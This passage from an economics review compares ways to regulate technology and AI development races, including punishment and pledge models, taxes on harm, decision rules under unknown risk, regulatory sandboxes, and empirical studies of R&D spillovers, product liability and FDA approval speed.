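At a loss of 1.5, punishers prevail across the entire dilemma zone, even though the punishment is very wasteful. The unsafe rival stops and the punisher moves backwards, so neither ever reaches the prize, and together they lose 1 point per round. Without punishment, a safe and an unsafe developer at p = 0.6 would together earn 61.56. The waste lasts only while punishers and unsafe developers still meet, but a full account of welfare has to include it.

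Punishment can do more lasting harm in the innovation zone. Suppose a punisher slows itself by only 0.1 steps to slow its rival by a full step. The punisher then moves at 0.9 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. We calculate that punishers can displace unsafe developers even at p = 0.2. If they do, average welfare falls from 61.6 to 51. Simulations by Han and colleagues show this kind of over-regulation when punishment slows the punisher a little and its target a lot.

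A rewarder, by contrast, gives up some of its own speed to help another safe developer move faster. If helping slows the rewarder by 1.5 steps and speeds up the other developer by 3, two rewarders each move 2.5 steps per round and earn 126 points, compared with 51 for two ordinary safe developers. But a safe developer that accepts help without returning it earns 401 against a rewarder, so rewarders soon disappear.

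Rewards can still be useful. In the dilemma zone, rewarders can displace unsafe developers before ordinary safe developers displace the rewarders. Unsafe developers can then return and restart the cycle. In the innovation zone, the cycle leads back to unsafe development, which is best for the group there, so rewards don't cause over-regulation. Han and colleagues find that punishment usually reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone at least as much as reward does, except when rewarding slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more.

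They measure how often developers are unsafe, not net welfare. To measure net welfare, the evaluator would also have to subtract the speed lost to punishment and add the speed gained from help. The value of that speed depends on whether welfare is counted per round or per race. Two rewarders finish in about 40 rounds instead of 100, which raises their payoff per round from 51 to 126. But they still share only one prize, so the gain nearly vanishes if welfare is counted per race.

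### Who should look for harm?

Regulators also spend money finding out what a product does. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus ask when the regulator should do this and when the firm should. The firm in their model divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating its possible harm, which they call responsible innovation. More investigation makes the firm less likely to succeed in developing the product. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market, and it must spend more to have a better chance of discovering the harm.

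Welfare in this model is the firm's profit plus consumers' benefit, minus harm and the cost of the regulator's investigation. Fines cancel out because they move money from the firm to consumers. They still affect welfare indirectly, because the regulator cares about consumers and ignores profits.

Suppose a product brings 1 point in profit and 1 point in benefits to consumers but does them 1.5 points of harm. Allowing it adds half a point to total welfare, but a regulator that counts only the effect on consumers sees a loss of half a point and bans it. If the firm has to pay consumers at least half a point, the regulator allows the product. The payment is a transfer, so it doesn't change total welfare directly, but welfare is half a point higher than under the ban.

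The regulator may also investigate too much. Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and discovering it with probability r costs r²/2, a cost function the paper uses in an illustration. The regulator is allowed to ban the product only if it has proof.

| Regulator's chance of discovering the harm | Cost of investigation | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.625 |
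| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best level of investigation is 50 per cent, but a regulator with an unlimited budget would choose 100 because it ignores the profit that a ban destroys. The extra spending cancels the entire gain from investigating, so a limit on the budget would raise welfare. If the expected harm is greater than profits and consumer benefits combined, the regulator instead investigates too little, unless it can take the firm's whole profit in fines.

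Figueroa and colleagues prove that if fines, bans and budgets lead the regulator to make the best decisions, the firm doesn't investigate how harmful its product is at all. When the expected harm is moderate, the product stays on the market as long as nobody knows how harmful it is, so evidence can only bring the firm fines or a ban. When the expected harm is large, evidence can save the product from a ban, but the firm loses all the profit to fines.

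To persuade the firm to investigate, the rules have to make the regulator's decisions worse. In the paper's examples, profits and consumer benefits are 1 point each. At an expected harm of 1.49, the planner's optimum has the firm spend 40 per cent of its resources on investigation. Getting it to do so would distort the regulator's choices too much, so the firm spends nothing on investigation under the best achievable regime.

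At an expected harm of 2.46, the distortion is worth accepting. The best regime bans products of unknown harm but keeps fines below the firm's profit, and the firm spends 46 per cent of its resources on investigation. The regulator has a 45 per cent chance of discovering the harm, compared with 64 per cent under the planner's optimum. Giving the regulator more money would weaken the firm's reason to investigate.

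Competition changes how much firms investigate. In another example, a monopolist spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on investigation. Two firms then compete for the whole market, and the winner depends partly on how much each spends on development and partly on luck.

| Role of luck (standard deviation) | Spent on investigation by each of two firms | Chance that at least one discovers the harm |
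|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 18.1% | 32.9% |
| 1.75 | 29.2% | 49.9% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 52.1% |

When luck matters little, neither firm will divert resources from the race, so the regulator has to do all the investigating. When luck matters more, each firm still investigates less than a monopolist would, but the two together are more likely to discover the harm. This assumes that every finding becomes public, since a firm that could hide bad news would add less to what the regulator knows.

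### Taxing harm or testing for it

If the government knows how harmful a product is likely to be, it can tax the developer instead of banning the product. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares a tax on expected harm, which the developer pays in advance, with a tax on realised harm, which it pays afterwards. The paper models a single developer, so its results don't account for the pressure to beat a rival.

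Suppose releasing a product would earn the developer 60 points and benefit nobody else, but has a 10 per cent chance of doing 1,000 points of harm to the public. The expected harm is 100, so releasing the product would lower expected welfare by 40. If the developer can lose at most 200 points, a tax on realised harm would cost it only 20 on average, so it would still release the product. A tax of 100 charged before release would stop it.

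Such taxes are also transfers. If the product earned 150 points instead, the developer would pay the 100-point tax in advance and still release it. Expected welfare would be 150 minus the expected harm of 100, or 50. An evaluator who subtracted both the harm and the tax would get −50 and wrongly conclude that the government should have stopped the release.

Guerreiro and colleagues doubt that a tax on expected harm would work in practice, because developers and regulators often disagree about the risk. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent expects to pay only 20 points in tax on realised harm, even if it could afford the full 1,000. To set the right tax in advance, the government would have to know what the developer really believes. The developer has reason to exaggerate its fears, presumably because a more worried developer needs a smaller tax to restrain it.

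A regulator can have a product tested on a small group before deciding whether to approve it. Suppose a product gives each user 10 points of benefit and does either 4 or 24 points of harm per user, with equal probability. The average harm is 14 points, so without a test it is best not to release the product. If a test on 1 per cent of users reveals the harm, the regulator can approve the product in the good case and reject it in the bad one. The expected gain is 3 points per potential user, minus 0.04 for the test group's expected losses.

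Real tests are less conclusive than this. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, some uncertainty remains after the test because short-term effects can differ from long-term ones. Approval also doesn't ensure that the developer chose the best product to develop.

Testing also takes time. If it uses up one of the product's ten useful years, the delay subtracts another 0.3 points per potential user, and the test is still clearly worthwhile. But in a race, a developer who tests voluntarily may also lose the prize to a rival who doesn't. A rule that makes every developer test for the same length of time removes that disadvantage, although users still lose out from the delay.

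## Comparing regimes when the risk is unknown

A test on a small group can reveal a product's harm before the regulator decides, but often the regulator has to choose a regime before learning the risk, and may never learn it. In the running example, the disaster probability p is unknown. Suppose p could be 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, only developers' welfare counts, and a safety mandate costs nothing to enforce.

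| Welfare per developer per round | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | Average at equal odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 61.6 | 30.8 | 51 | 47.8 | 30.8 | 20.2 |
| Safety mandate | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 10.6 |
| Regulator who knows p | 61.6 | 51 | 51 | 54.5 | 51 | 0 |

### Three decision rules

The expected-welfare rule weights each outcome by its probability. At equal odds the mandate wins by 3.2 points, but the result depends on the odds. If p can only be 0.2 or 0.6, and q is the probability that it is 0.2, no regulation is better when

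61.6q + 30.8(1 − q) > 51,

which requires q to be above about 66 per cent. A regulator who thinks the low risk somewhat more likely than the high one should therefore still impose the mandate, because a wrong decision to leave the race alone costs about twice as much as a wrong mandate.

A regulator who has no idea of the odds can choose the regime with the best worst case. That is again the mandate, with a worst case of 51 points against 30.8. The weakness of this rule is that it ignores the odds even when the regulator has good evidence about them. A regulator who is 99 per cent sure that p is 0.2 would still impose the mandate, even though doing so lowers expected welfare by 10.3 points.

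Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a regime achieves and what the best available regime would have achieved at the same risk. The largest regret from leaving the race unregulated is 20.2, when p is 0.6. The largest regret from the mandate is 10.6, when p is 0.2, so the mandate is the better choice under this rule.

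All three decision rules favor the mandate if it imposes no loss on developers. If each developer loses k points per round under the mandate, it remains the better choice on expected welfare up to k = 3.2, on regret up to k = 4.8 and on the worst case up to k = 20.2. Between 3.2 and 20.2, the choice depends on the decision rule, so the evaluator should say which one they used.

Critics have long objected that minimax regret can reverse the ranking of two options when a third is added, even if the third is rejected. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to speed up development, which would give 80 points at p = 0.2 and only 10 at the other two risks. Its largest regret is 41, so the regulator rejects it. But adding it to the options raises the mandate's regret at p = 0.2 to 29, while the largest regret of no regulation stays at 20.2. The regulator therefore now prefers no regulation to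 the mandate.

A regulator who oversees many separate races with the same unknown p can reduce the maximum regret by imposing the mandate on only some of them. If p is either 0.2 or 0.6 and the mandate covers 66 per cent of the races, the average regret is 7.0 points whichever value is correct, compared with a maximum of 10.6 if the mandate covers them all. Treating races differently also produces evidence about p, but firms in the same industry may reasonably object to racing under different rules.

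### What it is worth to know the risk

At equal odds, learning p before choosing would raise expected welfare from 51 to 54.5 points per developer per round, so the regulator should give up at most 3.5 points to learn p exactly. The whole gain comes from the possibility that p is 0.2, in which case the regulator would drop the mandate. Distinguishing 0.6 from 0.9 would not raise welfare here, since a free mandate gives 51 at both.

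If the risk p can only be 0.2 or 0.6, learning its value is worth most (7.0 points) when the regulator sees a 66 per cent chance that it is 0.2 and is indifferent between the regimes. It is worth less when the regulator is already nearly sure of p. If each disaster also reduces outsiders' welfare by 77 points, the mandate is at least as good at all three risks, so learning p could not change the decision and is worth nothing.

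*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives a larger example. A regulator has to fix how an AI developer divides its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. Customers must not lose more than 11.5 per cent of the value of their services over the dangerous period, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The paper considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works and how long the danger lasts. It measures regret as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best fixed division an informed regulator could have chosen.

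If customers can use all the computing power that research frees once the dangerous period ends, the minimax-regret rule raises safety research from 5 to 14.5 per cent of computing power, and the whole increase comes from customers' share.

| What turns out to be true | Probability of catastrophe under the rule | Regret, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's main assumptions | 58.1% | 0 |
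| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 96.8% | 0 |
| Safety research also makes AI more capable | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| The danger continues at full strength after the period | 99.3% | 0 |

The largest regret over all 13 possibilities is 5.9 points. Finding out whether safety research also makes AI more capable would reduce this regret to zero. If the research does make AI more capable, it costs customers less, and an informed regulator would buy more of it. Finding out whether safety research is productive would leave the largest regret at 5.9 points, because the rule is the best affordable one either way.

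A division can have low regret and still be dangerous. In the last row of the table, catastrophe is almost certain, but regret is zero because no other permitted division would have done better. A regulator facing that row should question the limits on delay and lost services, which the regret calculation takes as given. Differences between divisions in the probability of catastrophe also shrink as catastrophe approaches certainty, so measuring regret by the underlying rate of danger could favour another division.

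### Pledges that developers may refuse

A regulator may not need to know p if the regime lets developers respond to it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a pledge to the Han race model. Before each race, two developers can agree to work safely. The agreement holds only if both sign, and only signatories can be punished for unsafe work. The model has five strategies:

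| Strategy | Signs? | Behaviour if both sign | Behaviour without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punishing signer | Yes | Safe, and punishes a rival that cheats | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | – | Safe |

A punishing signer gives up some of its own speed to slow the cheat, as in the earlier model of punishment between developers. In a second version, an outside institution punishes instead of the signers.

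The pledge works because a signer doesn't stay safe against a rival who refuses to sign. When a signer meets an open risk-taker, both are unsafe and both earn 77(1 − p). Two signers earn 51 each. Leaving out any cost of signing, signers therefore prevail over open risk-takers when

51 + 77(1 − p) > 77(1 − p) + 77(1 − p), or p > 0.34.

This is the border above which safety is best for the developers as a group. Without the pledge, safe developers prevail only above 0.78.

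In the simulations by Han and colleagues, open risk-takers dominate in the innovation zone, punishing signers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe developers dominate at higher risks. By our calculation, signers should stay ahead of independent safe developers at higher risks too, but this doesn't affect welfare because both are safe. The paper reports how often developers are unsafe. If the best behaviour took over completely, welfare at the three risks would be 61.6, 51 and 51, the same as a regulator who knew p would achieve. Welfare in the simulations is somewhat lower because some developers in the dilemma zone remain unsafe.

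The pledge also avoids the over-regulation that can result from punishing all unsafe work when punishment is effective and takes few resources, because developers at p = 0.2 don't sign it.

An ordinary fine can also make developers' behaviour adjust to an unknown risk, if the regulator sets it at the right level. In the running example, a fine of about 50 points per round makes safety take over above p = 0.34 and leaves developers unsafe below it, because 50 points is roughly what an unsafe developer takes from a safe rival. But at p = 0.2 each developer would pay 50 of its 61.6 points in every round. Welfare is unaffected because the revenue is a transfer, but the industry would have strong reasons to resist the fine, whereas a pledge places no burden on developers who decline it.

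The main assumption is that someone can enforce the pledge. If an institution fines cheats at p = 0.6, the fine must exceed 20.1 points per round, the same as an ordinary fine, and inspectors must be able to detect unsafe work by signatories. If developers do the punishing, the outcome depends on how much progress the punisher gives up. A punisher that gives up 0.3 steps per round to slow a cheat by one step still wins the race, moving 0.7 steps per round to the cheat's 0.5. A punisher that gives up a full step stops moving and the cheat wins, so cheats survive in the simulations. Signatories who leave the punishing to others can also spread, which lets cheats spread too.

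The regime also protects only the developers, because signers prevail when safety benefits the two companies that sign, whatever happens to anyone else. If a disaster harmed outsiders by 77 points, developers at p = 0.2 would still decline to sign, and welfare would be 46.2 instead of the 51 under a mandate.

Finally, developers need some way to respond to the true risk, p. In the model, they copy whoever earned more, and earnings reflect p. That is plausible for a drug industry that runs many similar races. In a race that happens only once, there are no earlier winners or losers to copy, and developers may know p no better than the regulator.

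### Waiting while society learns

Another response to an unknown risk is to introduce the technology slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology may be harmless, or it may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If the disaster comes, sectors that have switched suffer damage, and some can't switch back.

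In the paper's example, society starts with a 20 per cent belief that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each quiet year makes a harmless technology more likely. After t years without a disaster, the belief that one is coming is

h = 0.2e^(−0.05t)/(0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8).

A sector should switch when this year's extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

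Q_N − Q_O > 0.05 × 0.5 × h × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and r is the discount rate, here 4 per cent. The 0.5 is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage, d, is a multiple of the new technology's output and ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors. The square bracket is the value of the old output that the sector permanently loses, plus the continuing damage in excess of the new technology's output.

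Both technologies start at the same quality, and the old one improves by 2 per cent a year. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

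The faster technology is slightly ahead at first because its advantage in output builds up sooner. After about 22 years, society should adopt it more slowly than the other technology. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 point a year is equivalent to losing 71 points today if it grows at 2.6 per cent, and 500 points if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The benefits grow at the same rate, but a short delay gives up only a few years of them, whereas the damage from getting stuck with a disastrous technology is permanent.

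The result depends on the assumption that damage rises in proportion to capability and exceeds the benefits in every sector. In an extension, Acemoglu and Lensman show that if a sector would still gain from the new technology after a disaster, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it sooner. They chose their numbers for illustration, and got the 20 per cent figure by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI.

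Unregulated firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this. In the slower-growing example, if damage in a sector is 5 times output and the firm bears 3 times output, the tax starts at 71 per cent of the sector's output and falls to 30 per cent after 20 years without a disaster. A single tax for all sectors may fail, since the most dangerous uses can be the most profitable and firms would then adopt those first. Acemoglu and Lensman propose instead letting low-damage sectors choose freely and banning the technology in high-damage sectors until a set date.

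### Learning by using the technology

In that model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that many harms appear only once a technology is in use. For example, researchers can test in a laboratory what a social media algorithm shows people, but not how millions of people will change their behaviour in response.

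Gans compares the two kinds of learning in a model with two periods. To see how they differ, suppose full use brings 1 point of benefit per period and does 4 points of harm if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. When society learns by use, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of full use. When it learns in the laboratory, we set the chance at 50 per cent regardless of use. We then calculate the best level of use in the first period:

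| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | By use, reversible | By use, irreversible | In the laboratory, reversible | In the laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 30 per cent chance of harm, the first period of full use loses 0.2 points on average. But it reveals whether the technology is harmful, so the regulator can then keep it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 points. The chance to resolve the uncertainty is therefore a reason to start using the technology despite the expected first-period loss.

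The case for allowing use in order to learn about the risk is weaker when society can't withdraw the technology. A regulator who puts the risk at 20 per cent then allows 69 per cent of full use instead of all of it. At a risk of 26 per cent, the regulator still allows 47 per cent of full use, but at 30 per cent the expected harm outweighs the value of learning, so the regulator allows none. If laboratory research can provide the evidence, use teaches nothing more, and because the technology can't be withdrawn, it is best to wait even at a risk of 20 per cent.

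Gans also finds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. If society can reduce the damage when it occurs, for instance through better defences against cyberattacks, it has less need to discover the damage early. When the technology is reversible, this preparation weakens the argument for using it to learn about its harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman mention learning through adoption as a subject for later work, so the two sides disagree mainly about which technology they have in mind, and less about logic. Advocates of waiting must assume that evidence will arrive without widespread use, that some uses are hard to undo, and that delay does little harm. In a race, they also need a way to make everyone wait, since a developer that waits alone loses the prize.

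Advocates of learning by use must assume that the harm appears early, that the regulator recognises it and can withdraw the technology in time, and that society can bear the damage done in the meantime. Gans's model builds in the first assumption, because full use always reveals a harm within one period, but a harm that takes decades to develop would go undetected in such a trial.

In the race model, the value of learning by experiment depends heavily on being able to bear the damage from a disaster. Suppose p, the probability that an unsafe developer has a disaster, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 and is the same in every future race. If the regulator leaves one race unregulated to learn about p, each developer gets on average 4.8 points per round less than under a mandate, or 320 points less over the race's 67 rounds. There is a 40 per cent chance that both unsafe developers escape disaster.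 The probability that p is 0.2 then rises to 80 per cent, and leaving later races unregulated yields 55.4 points per round, compared with 51 under the mandate. If either developer has a disaster, the regulator imposes the mandate. Averaged over both outcomes, the experiment adds 1.8 points per round to later races, so it makes up the initial loss after about 180 further rounds.

If a disaster in that first race would kill everyone, there is a 60 per cent chance that no later race takes place. This rules out learning by use, however valuable the information would be.

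### Sandboxes and speed limits

Regulators often know less than the firms they regulate, and may not know what those firms will discover or when. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed result whatever the firm learns as it develops a technology. The best rule resembles a regulatory sandbox, which lets a firm try out a new product within set limits. Under this rule, the firm pays a fixed fee to start, pays nothing more as it advances, and has to stop at a hard limit.

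Suppose a technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. If it is beneficial, taking it to level l is worth 12l to the firm and 12l to the rest of society. If it is harmful, the firm loses l² and society loses 2l². Without further information, society would do best to stop at level 3, but the firm would continue to level 6. Koh and Sanguanmoo's method sets a limit of 4, which maximizes the sum of the two expected payoffs, and a fee of 16, which is the firm's whole expected gain at that level. The regulator's expected payoff is then at least 24 (society's 8 plus the fee of 16), and no other rule can guarantee more.

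Because the firm faces no further charges, it remains free to respond to bad news. It is keener to continue than society is, so if it learns enough to want to stop early, society would want it to stop too. The hard limit is for mildly good news, after which the firm may want to continue when society would rather it stopped. Without such a limit, a firm that finds nothing wrong can grow a little more confident at each step and go much too far. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a constant tax on each step doesn't prevent this, and that the losses have no upper bound.

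*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning that comes with the passage of time. The best rule is now a cap that the regulator revises as its own evidence comes in. The regulator in this model doesn't count revenue, so with no new evidence the cap in the example would stay at 3. Suppose that after a year public evidence moves the chance of a beneficial technology to either 60 or 40 per cent, with equal probability. Suppose also that society receives its payoff in each of two years. Ignoring discounting, we calculate that the best cap is 2.6 in the first year, rising to 4.5 after good news and staying at 2.6 after bad news. The first-year cap is below 3 because development can't be undone if the news is bad. The expected total is 19.1 points, compared with 18 under a permanent cap of 3.

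The adaptive cap guarantees the regulator at least what it could achieve by controlling the technology directly with the evidence it has. The guarantee holds whatever else the firm learns, and even if the regulator misjudges the firm's share of the harm or the gain. If development proceeds in a finite number of steps, the adaptive cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace, which matters if the regulator can't bind its successors.

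Both guarantees are averages based on a chance of harm that the regulator and the firm are assumed to agree on at the start, so neither protects against getting that chance wrong. In the sandbox example, the guaranteed 24 points are the average of 64 if the technology is beneficial and −16 if it is harmful. If the true chance of a beneficial technology is 10 per cent and nobody finds out in time, the regulator's expected payoff is −8. A regulator who is worried about misjudging the odds needs to combine the cap with one of the decision rules above, for example by setting the cap for the most pessimistic odds that the evidence allows.

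The guarantee also has a drawback when the news is very good. A firm that becomes certain of the benefits at level 4 still has to stop there in the fixed sandbox, although everyone would gain if it continued. The regulator can't rely on the firm's report, since a mildly confident firm would make the same claim. An adaptive cap helps only as fast as the regulator's own evidence improves, which is a reason to spend money on expertise.

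Both papers model a single firm. In a race, a developer under a cap may lose the prize to a rival in a country without one, and firms press on partly because they fear being overtaken. The regulator would have to cap every serious competitor and would need a measure of scale that they can't easily disguise, such as the computing power used to train a model.

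## Filling the model with measured values

A regulator setting a cap, a fine or a mandate needs numbers for the particular race. Most numbers so far have been illustrative. Economists have measured some of the missing quantities in ordinary industries, including the value of research to people who didn't pay for it and the effect of regulation on innovation. The evidence for AI is much more limited.

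### What research is worth to everyone else

Whether a race attracts too much or too little research depends on the sales a firm takes from its rivals and the knowledge it passes on to others. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates these two effects by using the fact that a company's competitors and the firms that can learn from it are often different.

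One study of US firms measured how close each pair was in technology, based on the classes in which they held patents, and in the market, based on the industries in which they made their sales. Both measures run from 0 to 1. For example, a firm with half its patents in chips and half in displays has a technological closeness of 0.71 to a firm that patents only in chips, and of 0 to one that patents only in drugs. For each firm, the study then calculated two totals of all the other firms' research, one weighted by technological closeness and the other by market closeness, and estimated how the firm's value, patents and productivity responded to the two totals.

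A simple correlation between research and sales at related firms could mislead, because a boom in demand for phones, for example, would raise both. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms instead of 705 and with data up to 2015. They calculate the two returns as

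private return = (Y/G) × (ψ₁ − 0.5γ₁)

social return = (Y/G) × (ψ₁ + ψ₂).

The ratio of a firm's output to its accumulated research, Y/G, is 2.345 for the median firm. A 1 per cent increase in a firm's own research raises its output by ψ₁ = 0.015 per cent, and the same increase in its technological neighbours' research raises it by ψ₂ = 0.231 per cent. A 1 per cent increase in competitors' research lowers the firm's market value by 0.086 per cent (γ₁ = −0.086). Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this loss comes from lower output and half from lower prices.

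Multiplying out the terms shows where the return on an extra dollar of research comes from:

| Source | Output per year |
|---|---|
| The firm's own productivity | 3.5 cents |
| Sales taken from competitors | 10.1 cents |
| **Private return** | **13.6 cents** |
| Other firms' gains from the knowledge | 54.2 cents |
| **Social return (own productivity plus other firms' gains)** | **57.7 cents** |

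About three quarters of what the firm gains from its research comes at its competitors' expense, much as in the theory of patent races. But other firms gain about five times as much from the knowledge it produces as competitors lose in sales. Society therefore gains roughly four times as much as the firm, which suggests that firms do too little research overall. The earlier study estimated a social return of 55.0 per cent and a private return of 20.7 per cent, a ratio of 2.7. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the private return, which is harder to estimate than the social one.

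An evaluator can't use this ratio directly in the earlier patent-race example, because that example varied the ratio of society's total benefit to the winner's prize. The measured ratio is what a little more research adds for society divided by what it adds for the firm. For the 19th firm in that race to add four times as much for society as it expected to win, the invention would have to be worth 76 times the prize to society.

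The estimates also describe listed US firms that patent, and the formulas assume that all firms are the same size and equally connected. Lucking and colleagues measure output by sales, which leave out any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. Sales also leave out harm to bystanders, so a profitable product that slowly poisons people would count as a success.

### How much innovation a rule prevents

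In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by the US company Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business, and several stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants because failures of those products could themselves have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug and device regulator, also fell, by about half in the paper's preferred estimate. Foreign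 firms, which had better access to other suppliers, cut their implant patenting less than US firms did.

The decline affected valuable patents as well as minor ones. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant, and within about five years implant patenting had caught up with that of other devices. It didn't rise above that level, so the missing inventions appear to have been lost rather than postponed.

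To estimate what this cost, Galasso and Luo looked at four kinds of device, including pacemakers and artificial hips. They multiplied the number of missing devices by the number of operations and by the estimated value per operation of having one more device to choose from. This gives a loss of $11.9 billion a year, of which patients, doctors and hospitals bear about $10.6 billion. If each missing device had reached only 20 per cent of hospitals, the loss would be $4.1 billion.

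These figures mainly measure costs. They include injuries only to the extent that doctors and hospitals bear the cost, so a full evaluation would also have to count the injuries that greater caution prevented. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the extra liability would have had to save between 410 and 1,190 lives a year to justify its cost. The fall in patents does not show whether it saved that many.

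The effect also depends on who is liable. Two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo review found that greater liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, partly because firms invent safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) examines lawsuits against device makers themselves. Defendants and other firms selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products, but the decline didn't spread to other kinds of device, and patenting didn't fall. In a summary of that work, Galasso and Luo add that the slowdown was temporary and that product safety improved. A supplier that earns little from implants can leave the market more easily than a device maker can. In a technology race, the equivalent risk would be a liability rule that drove away a supplier every developer depended on.

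In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen study French rules that require firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their exports grows, firms with 45 to 49 employees increase their patenting less than other firms, presumably because growth would push them over the threshold.

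Aghion and colleagues treat the rule as a tax on profit and infer the tax rate from how patenting increases with employment. This increase is 0.949 times as steep for firms above the threshold as for small firms. In their model, this ratio equals (1 − τ)², where τ is the tax rate, so τ is about 2.6 per cent. They calculate that a tax of this size reduces innovation by 5.7 per cent and yearly growth from 1.72 to 1.62 per cent.

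Research uses resources that people could have consumed, so less innovation doesn't automatically mean lower welfare. After allowing for this saving, Aghion and colleagues put the welfare loss at at least 2.2 per cent of consumption. Earlier work found a further loss of 1.3 to 3.4 per cent from firms staying too small. The firms mostly gave up minor inventions, with little sign of a fall in the most cited patents, but allowing for this only reduces the 2.2 per cent figure to 2.1 per cent.

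This measure of welfare counts people's consumption but not what employees gain from a works council or a safer workplace. The rule would be worth keeping if those benefits exceeded the combined loss of 3.5 to 5.6 per cent of consumption. In a race, a regulator that applies its rules only above a threshold of computing power should expect developers to stay just below that threshold, and should count what they give up to do so.

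### A full evaluation: faster drug approval

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Faster review brings good drugs to patients sooner but may let more dangerous ones through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated both effects from drug sales, review times and withdrawals.

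Suppose a patented drug earns its maker $200 million a year and gives patients benefits worth $150 million more than they pay. If the FDA approves it six months sooner and the patent still expires on the same date, the maker gains $100 million and patients gain $75 million. The patients' part is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the maker can charge while the patent lasts. Philipson and colleagues therefore give a wide range for consumers:

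| Effect of the user-fee acts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Producers' gain | $7–11 billion |
| Consumers' gain | $7–20 billion |
| Total gain from speed | $14–31 billion |
| The same gain expressed as life-years | 140,000–310,000 |
| Life-years lost to unsafe drugs, at most | 56,000 |

To estimate the loss, they used the drugs that companies had submitted under the acts and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that the acts caused every withdrawal and that none of these drugs helped anyone. Both assumptions make the acts look worse, but the gain is still at least 2.5 times the loss.

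That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The life-years gained are the total dollar gain, including the drug companies' profits, converted at $100,000 per life-year, whereas the life-years lost are an estimate of actual harm to patients. At Jones's value of $250,000 per life-year, the 56,000 lost years are worth $14 billion, which equals the whole gain at the low end of the range.

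*Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) estimates the loss of safety at up to $5.6–16.6 billion and the gain at $18–31 billion, so even the lowest gain exceeds the highest loss. With the later paper's minimum gain of $14 billion, the same comparison gives a net loss of $2.6 billion. The acts probably raised welfare, but these figures don't rule out a loss.

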